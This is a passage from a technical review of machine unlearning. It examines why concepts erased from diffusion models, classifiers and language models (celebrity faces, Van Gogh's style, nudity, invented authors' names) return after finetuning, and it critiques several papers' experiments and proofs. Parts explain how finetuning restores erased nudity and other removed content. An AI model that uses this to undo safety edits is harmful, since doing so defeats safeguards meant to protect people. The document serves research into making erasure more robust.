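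UCE also fits poorly with the idea that only large edits last. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, counted the parameters that different methods change when they erase parachutes from Stable Diffusion 1.4. UCE changed 19 million, or 1.8% of the total, and ESD changed 816 million, or 76%. A method can change a few weights by a lot, so these counts measure how widely an edit spreads rather than how far it moves the model.

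Shi and colleagues' probe recovered objects and nudity from models that UCE had edited, so more thorough removal seems unlikely to explain UCE's resistance to relearning. A more likely reason is that UCE redirects specific names and explicitly preserves the model's responses to a list of others, so training on other celebrities does little to change its responses to the erased names. If this is right, UCE should do much worse when the finetuning data shows the target itself.

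### Finetuning on the target itself

Li and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with six methods, including their own, CeFlune. CeFlune finds the few parts of the network that respond most clearly to a concept and retrains only those. The researchers then tried to restore the style by training a small LoRA in the attention layers of the U-Net.

Each model trained for 100 steps, one image at a time, on a set of 2,000 Van Gogh images that the original model had generated, so it saw at most 100 of them. The results are erasure rates, the share of images in which a classifier did not detect the style. The classifier was lenient, since Van Gogh only had to be among its ten most likely artists, and it detected the style in every relevant image from the unedited model.

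CeFlune's erasure rate fell from 99% to 6.5% in 50 steps and to zero in 100. UCE, ESD, SPM and ConceptPrune ended between 1.5% and 18.5%. UCE therefore did not resist training on pictures of the target, although its erasure rate had less room to fall than the others' because it was only 43.5% before the training.

The exception was AdvUnlearn, whose rate fell from 92% to 72.5%. This may be partly because AdvUnlearn edits the text encoder, while the LoRA could change only the U-Net. Finetuning the text encoder as well might recover the style faster.

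Relearning also occurs in transformer-based image models, as Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Score Relearning*, report for FLUX.1-dev.

Li and colleagues also measured how erasing Van Gogh's style affected the styles of five other artists. If intact neighbouring styles speed up relearning, the models whose other styles were damaged most should have relearned Van Gogh most slowly. The classifier failed to detect the other artists' styles in 39.2% of images after ConceptPrune, 37.0% after ESD and 27.2% after AdvUnlearn, compared with 6.2% for the original model. But ConceptPrune and ESD lost most of their erasure within 100 steps, while AdvUnlearn kept most of it. Damage to neighbours therefore did not predict resistance to relearning in this small group, but this is weak evidence against a role for neighbours because the methods also differ in where they edit the model and how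 much of Van Gogh's style they leave behind.

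## How could shared features lead finetuning back to the erased concept?

Finetuning changes a model's weights to lower the loss on the finetuning data, and many of those weights also affect other concepts. If a change also lowers the loss on images of the erased concept, the model gets better at drawing that concept even though the finetuning data contains no images of it. Whether this happens at a given step depends on the gradients of the two losses.

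### What one training step does to the target

Let $\mathcal{L}_T(\theta)$ be the diffusion loss on captioned images of the target concept, and $\mathcal{L}_D(\theta)$ the loss on the finetuning data $D$. As before, a gradient step of size $\tau$ on the finetuning data changes the weights by $\Delta\theta=-\tau\nabla\mathcal{L}_D(\theta)$. If this change is small, the target's loss changes by about its own gradient times $\Delta\theta$:

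$$\mathcal{L}_T(\theta+\Delta\theta)-\mathcal{L}_T(\theta)\;\approx\;\nabla\mathcal{L}_T(\theta)\cdot\Delta\theta\;=\;-\tau\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_T(\theta)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_D(\theta)$$

The inner product on the right is the gradient alignment of the two datasets. The step makes the target easier to generate when this product is positive and harder when it is negative. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) uses the same formula to estimate how much a training example affects a model's predictions, and gives the error as of order $\tau^2$. Gao and colleagues' meta-unlearning also relies on gradient alignment.

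The inner product sums contributions only from the weights that finetuning trains. Two concepts that share features tend to have large gradients in the same weights, but the contributions from those weights can still cancel out. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) gives a related explanation for why Van Gogh's style returned after ESD-u, which edits the weights that ordinary finetuning updates, but not after ESD-x.

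Gradient alignment also links relearning to collateral damage. If the gradients of the target and a neighbouring concept are aligned, a step that raises the target's loss also raises the neighbour's, and a later step that repairs the neighbour lowers the target's loss. In *How Hard Can It Be?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) prove that when a small erasing step must raise the forget loss by a set amount and gradient lengths are fixed, the least possible harm to the retained data never falls as alignment rises. But alignment may change during erasure, so measuring it beforehand might not predict relearning.

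High gradient alignment doesn't necessarily mean that two concepts are closely related. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of forget and retain examples in image classifiers. It was 0.990 in one ordinary network and 0.999 in another, where 1 means the gradients point in the same direction.

The first step also doesn't reliably predict where a long run will end. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) studied image classifiers that had each unlearned one class. It measured a different kind of alignment, between artificial inputs and real images of the unlearned class. In theory, this alignment largely determines the expected effect of a single relearning step. But one unlearning method showed relatively little relearning despite positive alignment for several classes, while another showed consistently more relearning with alignment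 close to zero.

### An example with two weights

As an illustration, suppose a model has two weights, $w=(1,1)$, and its output for an input $x$ is $w\cdot x$. Erasure must bring the target's output to 0 and keep the neighbour's at 1. Only the weights $(1,-4/3)$ do both.

| Input | Features | Original output | Output after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Target | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.4 | 0 |
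| Benign input A | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.4 | −0.47 |
| Benign input B | (0.6, −0.8) | −0.2 | 1.67 |

The edit preserved the neighbour perfectly but damaged the other two benign inputs, which were not on the list of inputs to preserve. Suppose someone finetunes the model to restore the original output for one benign input. Each step changes the weights by 0.5 × error × input, where the error is the original output minus the current one.

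- **Neighbour:** The error is zero, so the weights don't change and the target stays at 0.
- **Input A:** The error is 1.87. One step moves the weights to (1.56, −0.59), and the target's output rises to about 0.90.
- **Input B:** The error is −1.87. One step moves the weights to (0.44, −0.59), but the target's output stays at 0.

With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient alignment in this model is

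$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_T\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}_D = e_T\,e_D\,(x_T\cdot x_D)$$

where $e_T$ and $e_D$ are the errors on the target and the finetuning input, measured against their original outputs. The neighbour shares features with the target, since $x_T\cdot x_D=0.8$, but it has no error to correct. Input B has a large error but shares nothing with the target, because its features are at right angles to the target's.

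The effect on the target also depends on the signs of the overlap and of the edit's change to the benign output. A benign input with features (0.8, −0.6) overlaps slightly with the target, but the edit raised this input's output from 0.2 to 1.6. One step towards restoring that output would move the target's output to about −0.20, further from its original value.

In this example, the step on input A is too large for the formula to predict the size of the change, though it gets the direction right. It predicts that the target's loss will fall by 1.25, which is more than the whole loss of 0.98, but the loss actually falls by 0.85.

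Input B is less harmless when finetuning also includes the neighbour. The step on B lowers the neighbour's output from 1 to 0.44, and training that corrects this error also raises the target's output. Training on B and the neighbour until both regain their original outputs returns the weights to (1, 1) and the target's output to 1.4.

Finetuning that repairs a benign concept damaged by erasure can also bring back the erased concept, even if the finetuning data never includes it. If erasure left a related benign concept intact, finetuning on that concept has no damage to repair. It still produces some gradient, because the new images differ from those the model would have generated and a diffusion model's noise predictions are never perfect.

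An intact neighbour can also help harmful finetuning by leaving less to learn. Suppose the edit had only set the second weight to zero, giving (1, 0). The target's output would be 0.8, all from the feature it shares with the neighbour, and finetuning on the target would only have to add 0.6. If the edit had removed the neighbour too, giving (0, 0), finetuning would have to add 1.4. At the step size used above, coming within 0.1 of the original output takes three steps with the neighbour intact and four without it.

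The intact neighbour doesn't give the model with weights (1, −4/3) this advantage. That model also starts from an output of 0 and needs four steps, because the edit cancels the shared feature's contribution. Deep networks may gain more from intact neighbours than this model does, since their earlier layers build features that later layers combine. If those features survive, the model may only have to learn how to combine them during finetuning.

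### Repair in trained networks

Let $v$ be the edit, defined as the erased weights minus the original ones. In a linear model, a finetuning step that pulls benign inputs towards their original outputs replaces $v$ with $(I-\tau M)\,v$, where $M$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over those inputs. The edit fades fastest in the directions most strongly represented in the benign inputs and remains in directions absent from them.

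*When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026) derives a similar filter for knowledge-graph embeddings. These models represent each person, place or other entity as a vector, and score facts about how entities are related. To make a model forget a fact, an unlearning method moves the vectors of its entities, which also makes the model worse at other true facts about them. Later training on true facts moves the vectors back, and the forgotten fact returns.

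Fazel and colleagues compared the edited models with models retrained from scratch without the forgotten facts, and gave both the same further training. The retrained models had no edit to undo, but they still recovered some of the facts because the rest of the graph implies them. In one setting, a model edited with GraphDPO ranked the forgotten facts almost as low as the retrained model did. After further training, the edited model recovered more than the retrained model, and the difference was about as large as the amount GraphDPO had removed.

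Repairing an edited model may also leave part of the edit in place. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) shows that, in linear models, erasure harms performance more on inputs more closely aligned with the deleted examples. Finetuning on all the retained data can make the edited model match a retrained one on that data, but the two may still differ on new inputs near the deleted examples.

Before machine unlearning existed, psychologists studied how relearning part of what was forgotten can improve memory of the rest. In one experiment, described in *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours*, people learned a scrambled keyboard layout and then partly forgot it. Relearning some of the letters improved their memory of the others. Linear networks show the same effect when forgetting consists of adding random noise to the weights. But repair can also move a forgotten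 item further from recovery.

Stone and Jupp (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, prove that the result reverses, on average, when forgetting shrinks all the weights towards zero. In their simulations, a network with 100 inputs learned two sets of 50 random associations, partly forgot both through shrinkage, and relearned one set, after which its error on the other set was higher. Relearning still moves the weights closer to where they began, but it also changes the outputs for the other set in ways unrelated to that set's associations. Erasure is neither random noise nor uniform shrinkage, so neither theorem applies to it directly.

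Small trained networks provide a more direct test. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained two-layer networks to recognise logical clauses, such as "variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true", and treated each clause as a concept. They erased one or two clauses in three ways:

- **Gradient ascent** raises the loss on the target clause.
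- **The task-vector method** finetunes a copy of the network on the target and subtracts the resulting weight change from the original.
- **Distillation** trains a new network, starting from random weights, to copy the old one on non-target data.

They then finetuned the networks for up to 60 epochs and counted a clause as recovered once the network recognised 80% of its examples. The table gives the median recovery time among the runs that reached 80%, with the share that didn't in brackets.

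| Erasure method | Finetuning data | Clauses with separate variables | Clauses with shared variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Other clauses | 37 epochs (54%) | 25 epochs (17%) |
| Task vector | Other clauses | 14 epochs (17%) | 6 epochs (0%) |
| Distillation | Other clauses | No recovery (100%) | 59 epochs (94%) |
| Gradient ascent | Target clause | 7 epochs (0%) | 6 epochs (0%) |
| Task vector | Target clause | 10 epochs (0%) | 5 epochs (0%) |
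| Distillation | Target clause | 17 epochs (0%) | 14 epochs (0%) |

After unlearning with gradient ascent or task vectors, finetuning on other clauses restored the target clause more often, and sooner, when those clauses shared variables with it. The target often came back even when they shared none, perhaps because different clauses can use the same neurons. The 80% criterion for recovery ignores false positives, so a network that had become more likely to accept any input might also count as recovered.

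Kodama and colleagues also compared the direction in which finetuning moved the weights with the direction of the original edit. For networks erased with task vectors, an average of at least 91% of the movement's length lay along the edit's direction in every condition. Random drift would be unlikely to produce such close alignment. The results for gradient ascent were less consistent. The measure doesn't show whether the weights moved back along the edit or further out, but most of the movement was probably backwards, since the target usually returned.

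The distilled networks had learned the other clauses but had never trained on the target. They took longer than the edited networks to learn the target from its own examples, and finetuning them on other clauses almost never produced it. In these small networks, knowledge of neighbours therefore doesn't fully explain how quickly the edited networks relearned the target, and something remaining from the original training probably helped. The comparison isn't perfect, because distillation also left the networks with very different weights.

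*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) studied image classifiers that had unlearned particular training examples. Finetuning them on only the retained examples raised accuracy on the forgotten ones from about 50% to nearly 100%, while a classifier retrained without the forgotten examples stayed at 50%. The distance between the original and edited weights helped predict resistance to relearning, which fits the idea that a small edit is easier to undo.

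*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests that the same kind of gradient coupling could help language models relearn erased knowledge. Training on related text may affect answers that contain the erased knowledge more than answers that don't. The theory covers only knowledge that a model acquired through finetuning, not pretraining.

### A linear diffusion model

Suriyakumar and colleagues tried to prove that overlap causes relearning in a simplified diffusion model. A single matrix $W$ predicts the noise $\epsilon$ in an image $x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\alpha_t$ is the earlier $\bar\alpha_t$. The loss is the expected value of $\|Wx_t-\epsilon\|^2$. The finetuning images $x_0$ have covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how they vary in each direction.

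The erased concept occupies a subspace $\mathcal{C}$, a set of directions in the space of images. The matrix $P_\mathcal{C}$ projects onto $\mathcal{C}$, keeping only the part of a vector that lies in those directions. Erasure counts as successful when $P_\mathcal{C}W=0$, which means that the model predicts no noise there. The finetuning gradients span another subspace, $\mathcal{S}$, and the overlap is

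$$\gamma=\lambda_{\min}(P_\mathcal{S}P_\mathcal{C}P_\mathcal{S})$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ denotes the smallest eigenvalue. Suriyakumar and colleagues give a lower bound on the gradient in the erased subspace,

$$\|P_\mathcal{C}\nabla_W\mathcal{L}_t\|_F\;\ge\;2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

and another on the resulting change in the weights,

$$\|P_\mathcal{C}\Delta W\|_F\;\ge\;\frac{2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}}{\alpha_t\lambda^{\mathcal{C}}_{\max}+(1-\alpha_t)}$$

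Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and $\lambda^{\mathcal{C}}_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the finetuning images within $\mathcal{C}$. Under the gradient bound, more overlap or more noise guarantees a larger gradient. Under the update bound, even a small gradient can cause a large weight change where the finetuning images vary little. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that any overlap between the two subspaces makes some relearning inevitable.

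#### The gradient does not depend on the finetuning images

The gradient in this model can be calculated exactly. Assuming, as the proof does, that the images average to zero and are independent of the noise, it is

$$\nabla_W\mathcal{L}_t = 2\,\mathbb{E}[(Wx_t-\epsilon)x_t^\top] = 2\big(W[\alpha_t\Sigma+(1-\alpha_t)I]-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,I\big)$$

Projecting onto $\mathcal{C}$ and setting $P_\mathcal{C}W=0$ removes the term that contains $\Sigma$ and leaves

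$$P_\mathcal{C}\nabla_W\mathcal{L}_t=-2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,P_\mathcal{C}$$

Every training image contains noise in every direction, including the erased ones, and a model with $P_\mathcal{C}W=0$ has to learn to predict that noise again. The expected gradient in the erased subspace is therefore the same whatever the finetuning images show, whether celebrities, fish or nothing at all.

The gradient bound still holds because its right-hand side never exceeds the exact value. But overlap does not cause the gradient, so the bound doesn't support the explanation Suriyakumar and colleagues draw from it. Their proof contains the key calculation, in which the images drop out, but they don't discuss what this implies.

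#### The overlap can be zero when the subspaces overlap

The smallest eigenvalue is also a poor measure of overlap. As the formula stands, $\gamma$ is zero unless both $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{C}$ fill the whole space, because any direction outside $\mathcal{S}$ gives an eigenvalue of zero, and if $\mathcal{S}$ is the whole space, so does any direction perpendicular to $\mathcal{C}$. In every interesting case, both bounds then reduce to the statement that a size is at least zero.

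Even on a more generous reading, where only directions within $\mathcal{S}$ count, $\gamma$ is still zero whenever $\mathcal{S}$ contains any direction perpendicular to $\mathcal{C}$. In three dimensions, let $\mathcal{C}$ be the first axis and $\mathcal{S}$ the plane of the first two axes. The finetuning subspace $\mathcal{S}$ contains the whole erased subspace $\mathcal{C}$, yet $\gamma$ is zero because the second axis is perpendicular to $\mathcal{C}$. The bounds therefore don't establish that any overlap is enough.

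Suriyakumar and colleagues state the update bound for any update within $\mathcal{C}$, which can't be right, since an update of zero is within $\mathcal{C}$ and violates the bound. Their proof covers only one gradient step, with the step size that lowers the loss most. Combining the gradient bound with their lemma also gives half the value stated in the proposition. If $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{C}$ are the same single direction, the optimal step has exactly this smaller size, so the extra factor of two appears to be a mistake.

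#### What the weights mean for generated images

When the weights in the erased subspace come back, the erased content doesn't necessarily return with them. The model estimates the clean image by subtracting its predicted noise:

$$\hat{x}_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,Wx_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

If $W$ is zero in some direction, the model removes no noise there and treats everything it finds, including noise, as part of the picture. This is an odd definition of successful erasure. In a direction where the finetuning images have variance $\lambda$ and are uncorrelated with other directions, the best weight is

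$$w^*=\frac{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}{\alpha_t\lambda+1-\alpha_t}$$

For $\alpha_t=0.5$, this weight is 0.71 when $\lambda=1$ and 1.41 when $\lambda=0$. It is largest when the finetuning images contain nothing in that direction, in which case the model predicts that everything there is noise and removes it. *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) similarly shows that, for images with a Gaussian distribution, the best denoiser multiplies each direction by $\lambda/(\lambda+\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, so it completely removes directions without variance. The large weight change that Suriyakumar and colleagues take as a sign of relearning may therefore mean that the model has learned to keep the erased content out.

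A different definition of erasure makes the model fit their idea better. Suppose that the erased model removes everything in the erased directions, so that $P_\mathcal{C}W=P_\mathcal{C}/\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$. The gradient there becomes

$$P_\mathcal{C}\nabla_W\mathcal{L}_t=\frac{2\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}\,P_\mathcal{C}\Sigma$$

This gradient is zero when the finetuning images don't vary in the erased directions. If they do, the gradient depends on how they vary, and finetuning lets some content through again, as the overlap explanation predicts. The model learns this content from the finetuning images, so this mechanism could explain how pictures of skin help bring back nudity, but not how pictures of other celebrities restore Jennifer Aniston's particular face.

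Under either definition, the linear model has no text prompt, so it can't represent an edit that only breaks the link between a name and an image. It also has no separate layers, so it can't explain why celebrities returned after ESD but hardly at all after UCE. Suriyakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only the linear case and may not extend to nonlinear models.

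## Is it the relatedness of the finetuning data that brings the concept back?

Relatedness probably helps, but the image experiments don't isolate its effect. Finetuning on pictures of related concepts can bring an erased concept back, and so can finetuning on largely unrelated ones. The finetuning pictures may resemble the target in form rather than subject, or further training may undo the edit regardless of what the pictures show. The clearest tests of these explanations come from language models and small networks.

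### Finetuning on related pictures

George and colleagues erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then finetuned the model on ten other concepts, one after another. GPT-4o listed the ten concepts for each erased concept, from most to least similar. The list for "golf ball" began with golf clubs, golf tees, driving ranges and miniature golf, continued with tennis balls, baseball gloves and soccer balls, and ended with frisbees, yoga mats and piano keyboards.

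The researchers tried to keep the target out of the finetuning data. GPT-4o wrote 50 prompts for each concept without naming the target, and Stable Diffusion 3 turned them into images. Golf clubs and tees often appear with golf balls, so the researchers used negative prompts, which steer a generator away from named content, and removed any image in which a classifier still found the target. They finetuned the model on each concept for eight epochs, then used a classifier to look for the target in 100 images generated from prompts that named it.

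The table shows the share of images in which the classifier found the target, for some of the cases where erasure had mostly worked. Receler is a method that adds small trained modules to the network.

| Target | Method | Before finetuning | After 4 concepts | After 7 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | ESD-u | 0% | 34% | 53% | 54% |
| Golf ball | SalUn | 0% | 35% | 53% | 46% |
| Golf ball | MACE | 0% | 11% | 15% | 15% |
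| Golf ball | UCE | 1% | 1% | 10% | 11% |
| Golf ball | Receler | 0% | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Van Gogh's style | ESD-u | 8% | 29% | 43% | 44% |
| Van Gogh's style | Receler | 0% | 7% | 7% | 13% |
| Pikachu | ESD | 0% | 22% | 23% | 39% |
| Nudity | ESD | 24% | 76% | 76% | 73% |
| Nudity | Receler | 0% | 53% | 58% | 61% |

*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* overstates this study's results by citing it as showing revival with every method it examined. George and colleagues count a concept as revived when the classifier finds it in at least 30% of images and the CLIP score is within 0.02 of the original model's. By that standard, golf balls never returned after UCE, MACE or Receler.

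The same standard misses a large change for nudity. After finetuning, Receler still mostly kept golf balls and Van Gogh out of its images, but the classifier found nudity in 61% of them. George and colleagues don't count this as a revival because the CLIP score stayed too low. The result fits the idea that a model can assemble nudity from benign parts. But finetuning on related concepts might also produce more bare skin in general, which the classifier could mistake for nudity.

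#### Did related pictures do more than unrelated ones?

With ESD-u, the share of images with golf balls rose by 34 percentage points over the first four finetuning concepts, 19 over the next three and 1 over the last three. If the golf concepts came first, this is what we would expect if relatedness mattered. But the gains may also have levelled off because the model had already recovered much of what it could. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that more finetuning brings back more of a concept, and here each later concept added to all the earlier finetuning.

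Other targets don't show the same pattern. Pikachu gained 1 point between the fourth and seventh concepts and 16 points over the last three. With MACE, the share of images with dogs fell from 28% to 17% over the first seven concepts and then rose to 49%.

The order of the concepts is uncertain, because George and colleagues describe it once as ascending similarity to the target and once as ascending semantic distance, which is the opposite. If the least similar concepts came first, then finetuning on pianos, yoga mats, frisbees and soccer balls brought golf balls back in a third of the images, and the golf equipment at the end added almost nothing.

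*Projected Gradient Unlearning* repeated the ten-stage procedure with the most closely related concepts first. Golf balls erased with ESD-u returned after finetuning on the first concept, instead of the fourth as in the original study. Van Gogh's style returned after the sixth instead of the fifth. The number of concepts needed is therefore not a stable measure of how closely the data relate to the target.

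A better design starts every run from the same erased model. George and colleagues also did this, finetuning on one concept at a time and counting the epochs until the CLIP score came within 0.02 of the original model's, up to a limit of 91. But the CLIP score measures how well an image matches the whole prompt, and the test prompts included "Golf ball on grassy course". A model finetuned on driving ranges might score higher because it draws better grass, even if it draws no ball. After erasure with the SPM method, the score was already 0.32, compared with 0.33 for the original model, although only 29% of the images contained a golf ball. So a faster rise in the CLIP score after related finetuning wouldn't show that the target had returned faster.

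### Shared form in language models

Related examples often share wording and structure as well as a subject. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of shared wording and structure from that of a shared subject in language models.

BLUR is a benchmark that sorts finetuning text into three levels of topical relevance. For a model that has unlearned Harry Potter trivia, the levels are text about Harry Potter, text about wizards in general, and "Lorem ipsum" filler. In the results published with BLUR, models relearned more from more relevant text. But the sets differed in size, and each model made one pass through its set, so models with larger sets trained for more steps.

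Yoon and colleagues finetuned on every set for the same number of steps and reported the best score at any step. Most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared, and in the Harry Potter test the filler worked about as well as the other two sets.

#### The test with fictitious authors

The main experiment used TOFU, a dataset of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters had learned all of them, and Yoon and colleagues made it unlearn ten. They then tried to recover the answers to questions that gave an author's birthplace and date of birth and asked for the full name. They compared two finetuning sets:

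- **Same topic:** other questions about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born.
- **Same form:** questions that asked for the full names of different authors.

They measured similarity of form by comparing the strings of characters:

$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d_{\text{Lev}}(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

Here $|s|$ is the length of string $s$, and $d_{\text{Lev}}$ is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other. Identical strings score 1. Average similarity to the target questions was 0.45 for the same-form set and 0.23 for the same-topic set.

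Finetuning on the same-form set brought back more names than finetuning on the same-topic set after all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same-form set began to restore the names after a few finetuning steps, while the same-topic set restored none even with long finetuning.

This is surprising because the same-topic set contains the missing names. Its answers include "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait". But the set trains the model to go from a name to a birthplace, while the test requires going from a birthplace to a name, and language models don't always learn a fact in both directions.

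The two sets also differ in more than topic and form. The same-topic questions came from the material the model was made to forget, while the same-form questions came from material it was meant to retain. The same-form questions also ask for the same kind of answer as the target, so they share its task as well as its wording. A stricter test would include questions worded almost like the target that ask for a different kind of answer.

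The string measure is also crude. In the Harry Potter test, similarity to the target was 0.189 for text about Harry Potter, 0.177 for text about wizards and 0.182 for "Lorem ipsum" filler. Yoon and colleagues say the close scores help explain why all three sets worked about equally well. But the measure scores filler and English prose about the same, so it probably captures little about syntax when similarity is this low.

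#### Why wording might matter

Yoon and colleagues divided each target answer into a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and the keyword to be forgotten, which is the name. They then calculated

$$\text{Loss ratio}=\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{template}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{keyword}}}$$

where each loss is the average negative log-likelihood of those tokens. A higher ratio means that the model finds the template less likely relative to the name. The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, so the unlearning suppressed the stock phrase more than the name. Finetuning on other authors with the same phrase could then restore the template, and the name could follow.

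The same-form set was also more similar to the target than the same-topic set was, in both internal representations and loss gradients. Shared form, rather than shared subject matter, could therefore explain why the concept returns. That explanation is still compatible with overlap inside the model, since the same-form and target questions overlap through their wording.

Their remedy is to vary the wording of the target questions before unlearning. Paraphrasing the questions with GPT-4o lowered their average similarity to the same-form set from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 unlearning steps with the varied questions, finetuning no longer brought the names back. The loss ratio also settled near 1, which suggests the model suppressed names and templates about equally.

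The remedy also better preserved the model's answers about authors it should retain. On questions about them, ROUGE, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording the model reproduces, was 0.10 after ordinary unlearning and 0.41 after unlearning with varied questions. The same-form finetuning questions were about these retained authors, so ordinary unlearning had left much more for finetuning to repair. The remedy may therefore work partly by limiting damage to neighbouring concepts.

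### What counts as shared form in an image model?

The most obvious link between finetuning and test prompts is a shared template, such as the "A portrait of" that Suriyakumar and colleagues used in both. George and colleagues' finetuning prompts had no fixed template, yet golf balls still returned after ESD-u and SalUn had erased them. So concepts can return without a shared template, though shared wording may still help.

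Template suppression may also matter less for some erasure methods. ESD can train on a bare name such as "Van Gogh", which has no surrounding phrase to suppress. MACE also edits the surrounding words, so it would be a better method for testing the effect of shared wording.

Images can also share composition. A picture of a golf tee with the ball removed still has the grass, the close-up view and the place where the ball would be. Finetuning on images of an orange on a tee would keep this layout but change the subject.

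Two objects can look alike without being related in meaning. *Projected Gradient Unlearning* indirectly tested which kind of similarity matters more by using groups of benign concepts to protect an erased model against later finetuning. After erasure with ESD-u, golf balls returned at the first finetuning stage without protection, at the second when the protective group was other sports balls, and at the fourth when it was objects that look like golf balls, such as pearls, marbles and eggs. This suggests that appearance matters more than category, but the evidence comes from a single target, and the groups served as protection rather than as finetuning data. George and colleagues' list couldn't test this, because it came from a language model's judgement of meaning and didn't include eggs or pearls.

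### Does finetuning simply undo the edit?

Kodama and colleagues considered two explanations for why erased clauses returned in their small logical networks after finetuning on other clauses. The edit that erased a clause might be so slight that almost any change to the weights undoes it. Or the erased clause might share features with other clauses, so that training on them moves those features back towards their original values.

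To choose between these explanations, they compared directions of movement. For each neuron and clause, they took the weights on the clause's variables and calculated the change that separates the erased model from the original, $d_0$, and the change made by finetuning, $d_f$. They split $d_f$ into a part parallel to $d_0$ and a part at right angles to it. The parallel fraction is

$$\frac{\|d_f^{\parallel}\|}{\|d_f\|}=\frac{|d_f\cdot d_0|}{\|d_f\|\,\|d_0\|}$$

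The absolute cosine similarity between the edit and the weight change from finetuning is 1 if finetuning moves the weights along the line of the edit and 0 if it moves them at right angles to it. For a clause with four variables, a random direction would give about 0.42 on average.

After erasure with task vectors and finetuning on other clauses, the fraction for the target clause averaged 0.99 or 1.00, whether or not those other clauses shared variables with it.

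A high fraction is weaker evidence of a targeted reversal than it seems, because the fraction was also between 0.96 and 0.99 for clauses that were never erased. If the edit and finetuning each change all four weights by about the same amount, the fraction will be close to 1 whichever way finetuning moves them. The result may therefore partly reflect how simple the networks are.

These edits were also small. The cosine distance between the original and edited weights (0 means the same direction, 1 means a right angle) was at most 0.002 after gradient ascent and 0.017 after task vectors. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports a similar weakness in larger classifiers, where many methods leave the hidden features in place and mainly break their connection to the final classification.

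#### Where finetuning can reach

Finetuning can undo an edit only in weights that the new data change. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) explain why relearning should therefore depend on overlap between the finetuning data and the erased concept. In a linear layer, the gradient of each weight is proportional to its input activation. If the finetuning data never activate that input, the weight keeps its edited value. An edit to weights used mainly for the erased concept should therefore survive finetuning on benign data.

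Researchers built a score that is high when an edit falls on weights used more for forgotten than for retained material. Across 30 unlearned language models, those with higher scores tended to relearn less (rank correlation −0.78). The overall distance the weights had moved was less closely related to relearning (−0.36). The researchers finetuned the models on both forgotten and retained material, so this was not a test of benign finetuning.

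The score mainly separates methods that prune weights (set selected ones to zero) from methods that change most weights slightly. It gives little indication of which of the latter will resist relearning. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, these four methods all scored 0.004 or less, and the model treated with the highest-scoring one relearned the most after finetuning on retained data, which is the opposite of what the score should predict. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the score distinguishes these methods only coarsely.

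### Models that never learned the target

Chen and colleagues' TOFU tests included a model trained on the retained authors (the neighbours) but never on the authors the other models were made to forget (the target). This helps to separate the effect of neighbours from that of residue. The table gives each model's extraction strength, a measure of how readily it reproduces the forgotten answers, before and after finetuning on three kinds of data. NPO trains the model to treat the forgotten answers as undesirable, and RMU disrupts the model's internal activations on forgotten text.

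| Model | Before | Retained data | Forgotten data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the target | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.153 | 0.401 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.197 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.742 |

Finetuning on retained data brought back some of the forgotten answers in all three unlearned models, but it had no effect on the model that had never learned them. Even finetuning on both kinds of data raised that model's score only to 0.071, while the RMU model reached 0.742. Most of the relearning must therefore have depended on something left over from the original training.

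Facts about invented authors are an extreme case, since, as with Jennifer Aniston's face, knowledge of the neighbours can't supply what is missing.

Siddiqui and colleagues' results on image classifiers suggest that the answer depends on how unusual the forgotten examples are. When the examples were typical of their class, unlearned models behaved much like models retrained without them, presumably because other pictures of aeroplanes teach a model to recognise a typical aeroplane. The unlearned models recovered more than the retrained ones only when the examples were atypical, so other pictures of aeroplanes were apparently not enough to teach a model to recognise an unusual one.

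Kodama and colleagues' distilled networks, which had never learned the target either, all reached the 80% mark when finetuned on the target alone. None reached it within 60 epochs when finetuned on all the clauses, including the target. Knowing the neighbouring clauses and continuing to train on them may therefore have hindered learning the target, unless the networks finetuned only on the target reached the mark by accepting almost any input.

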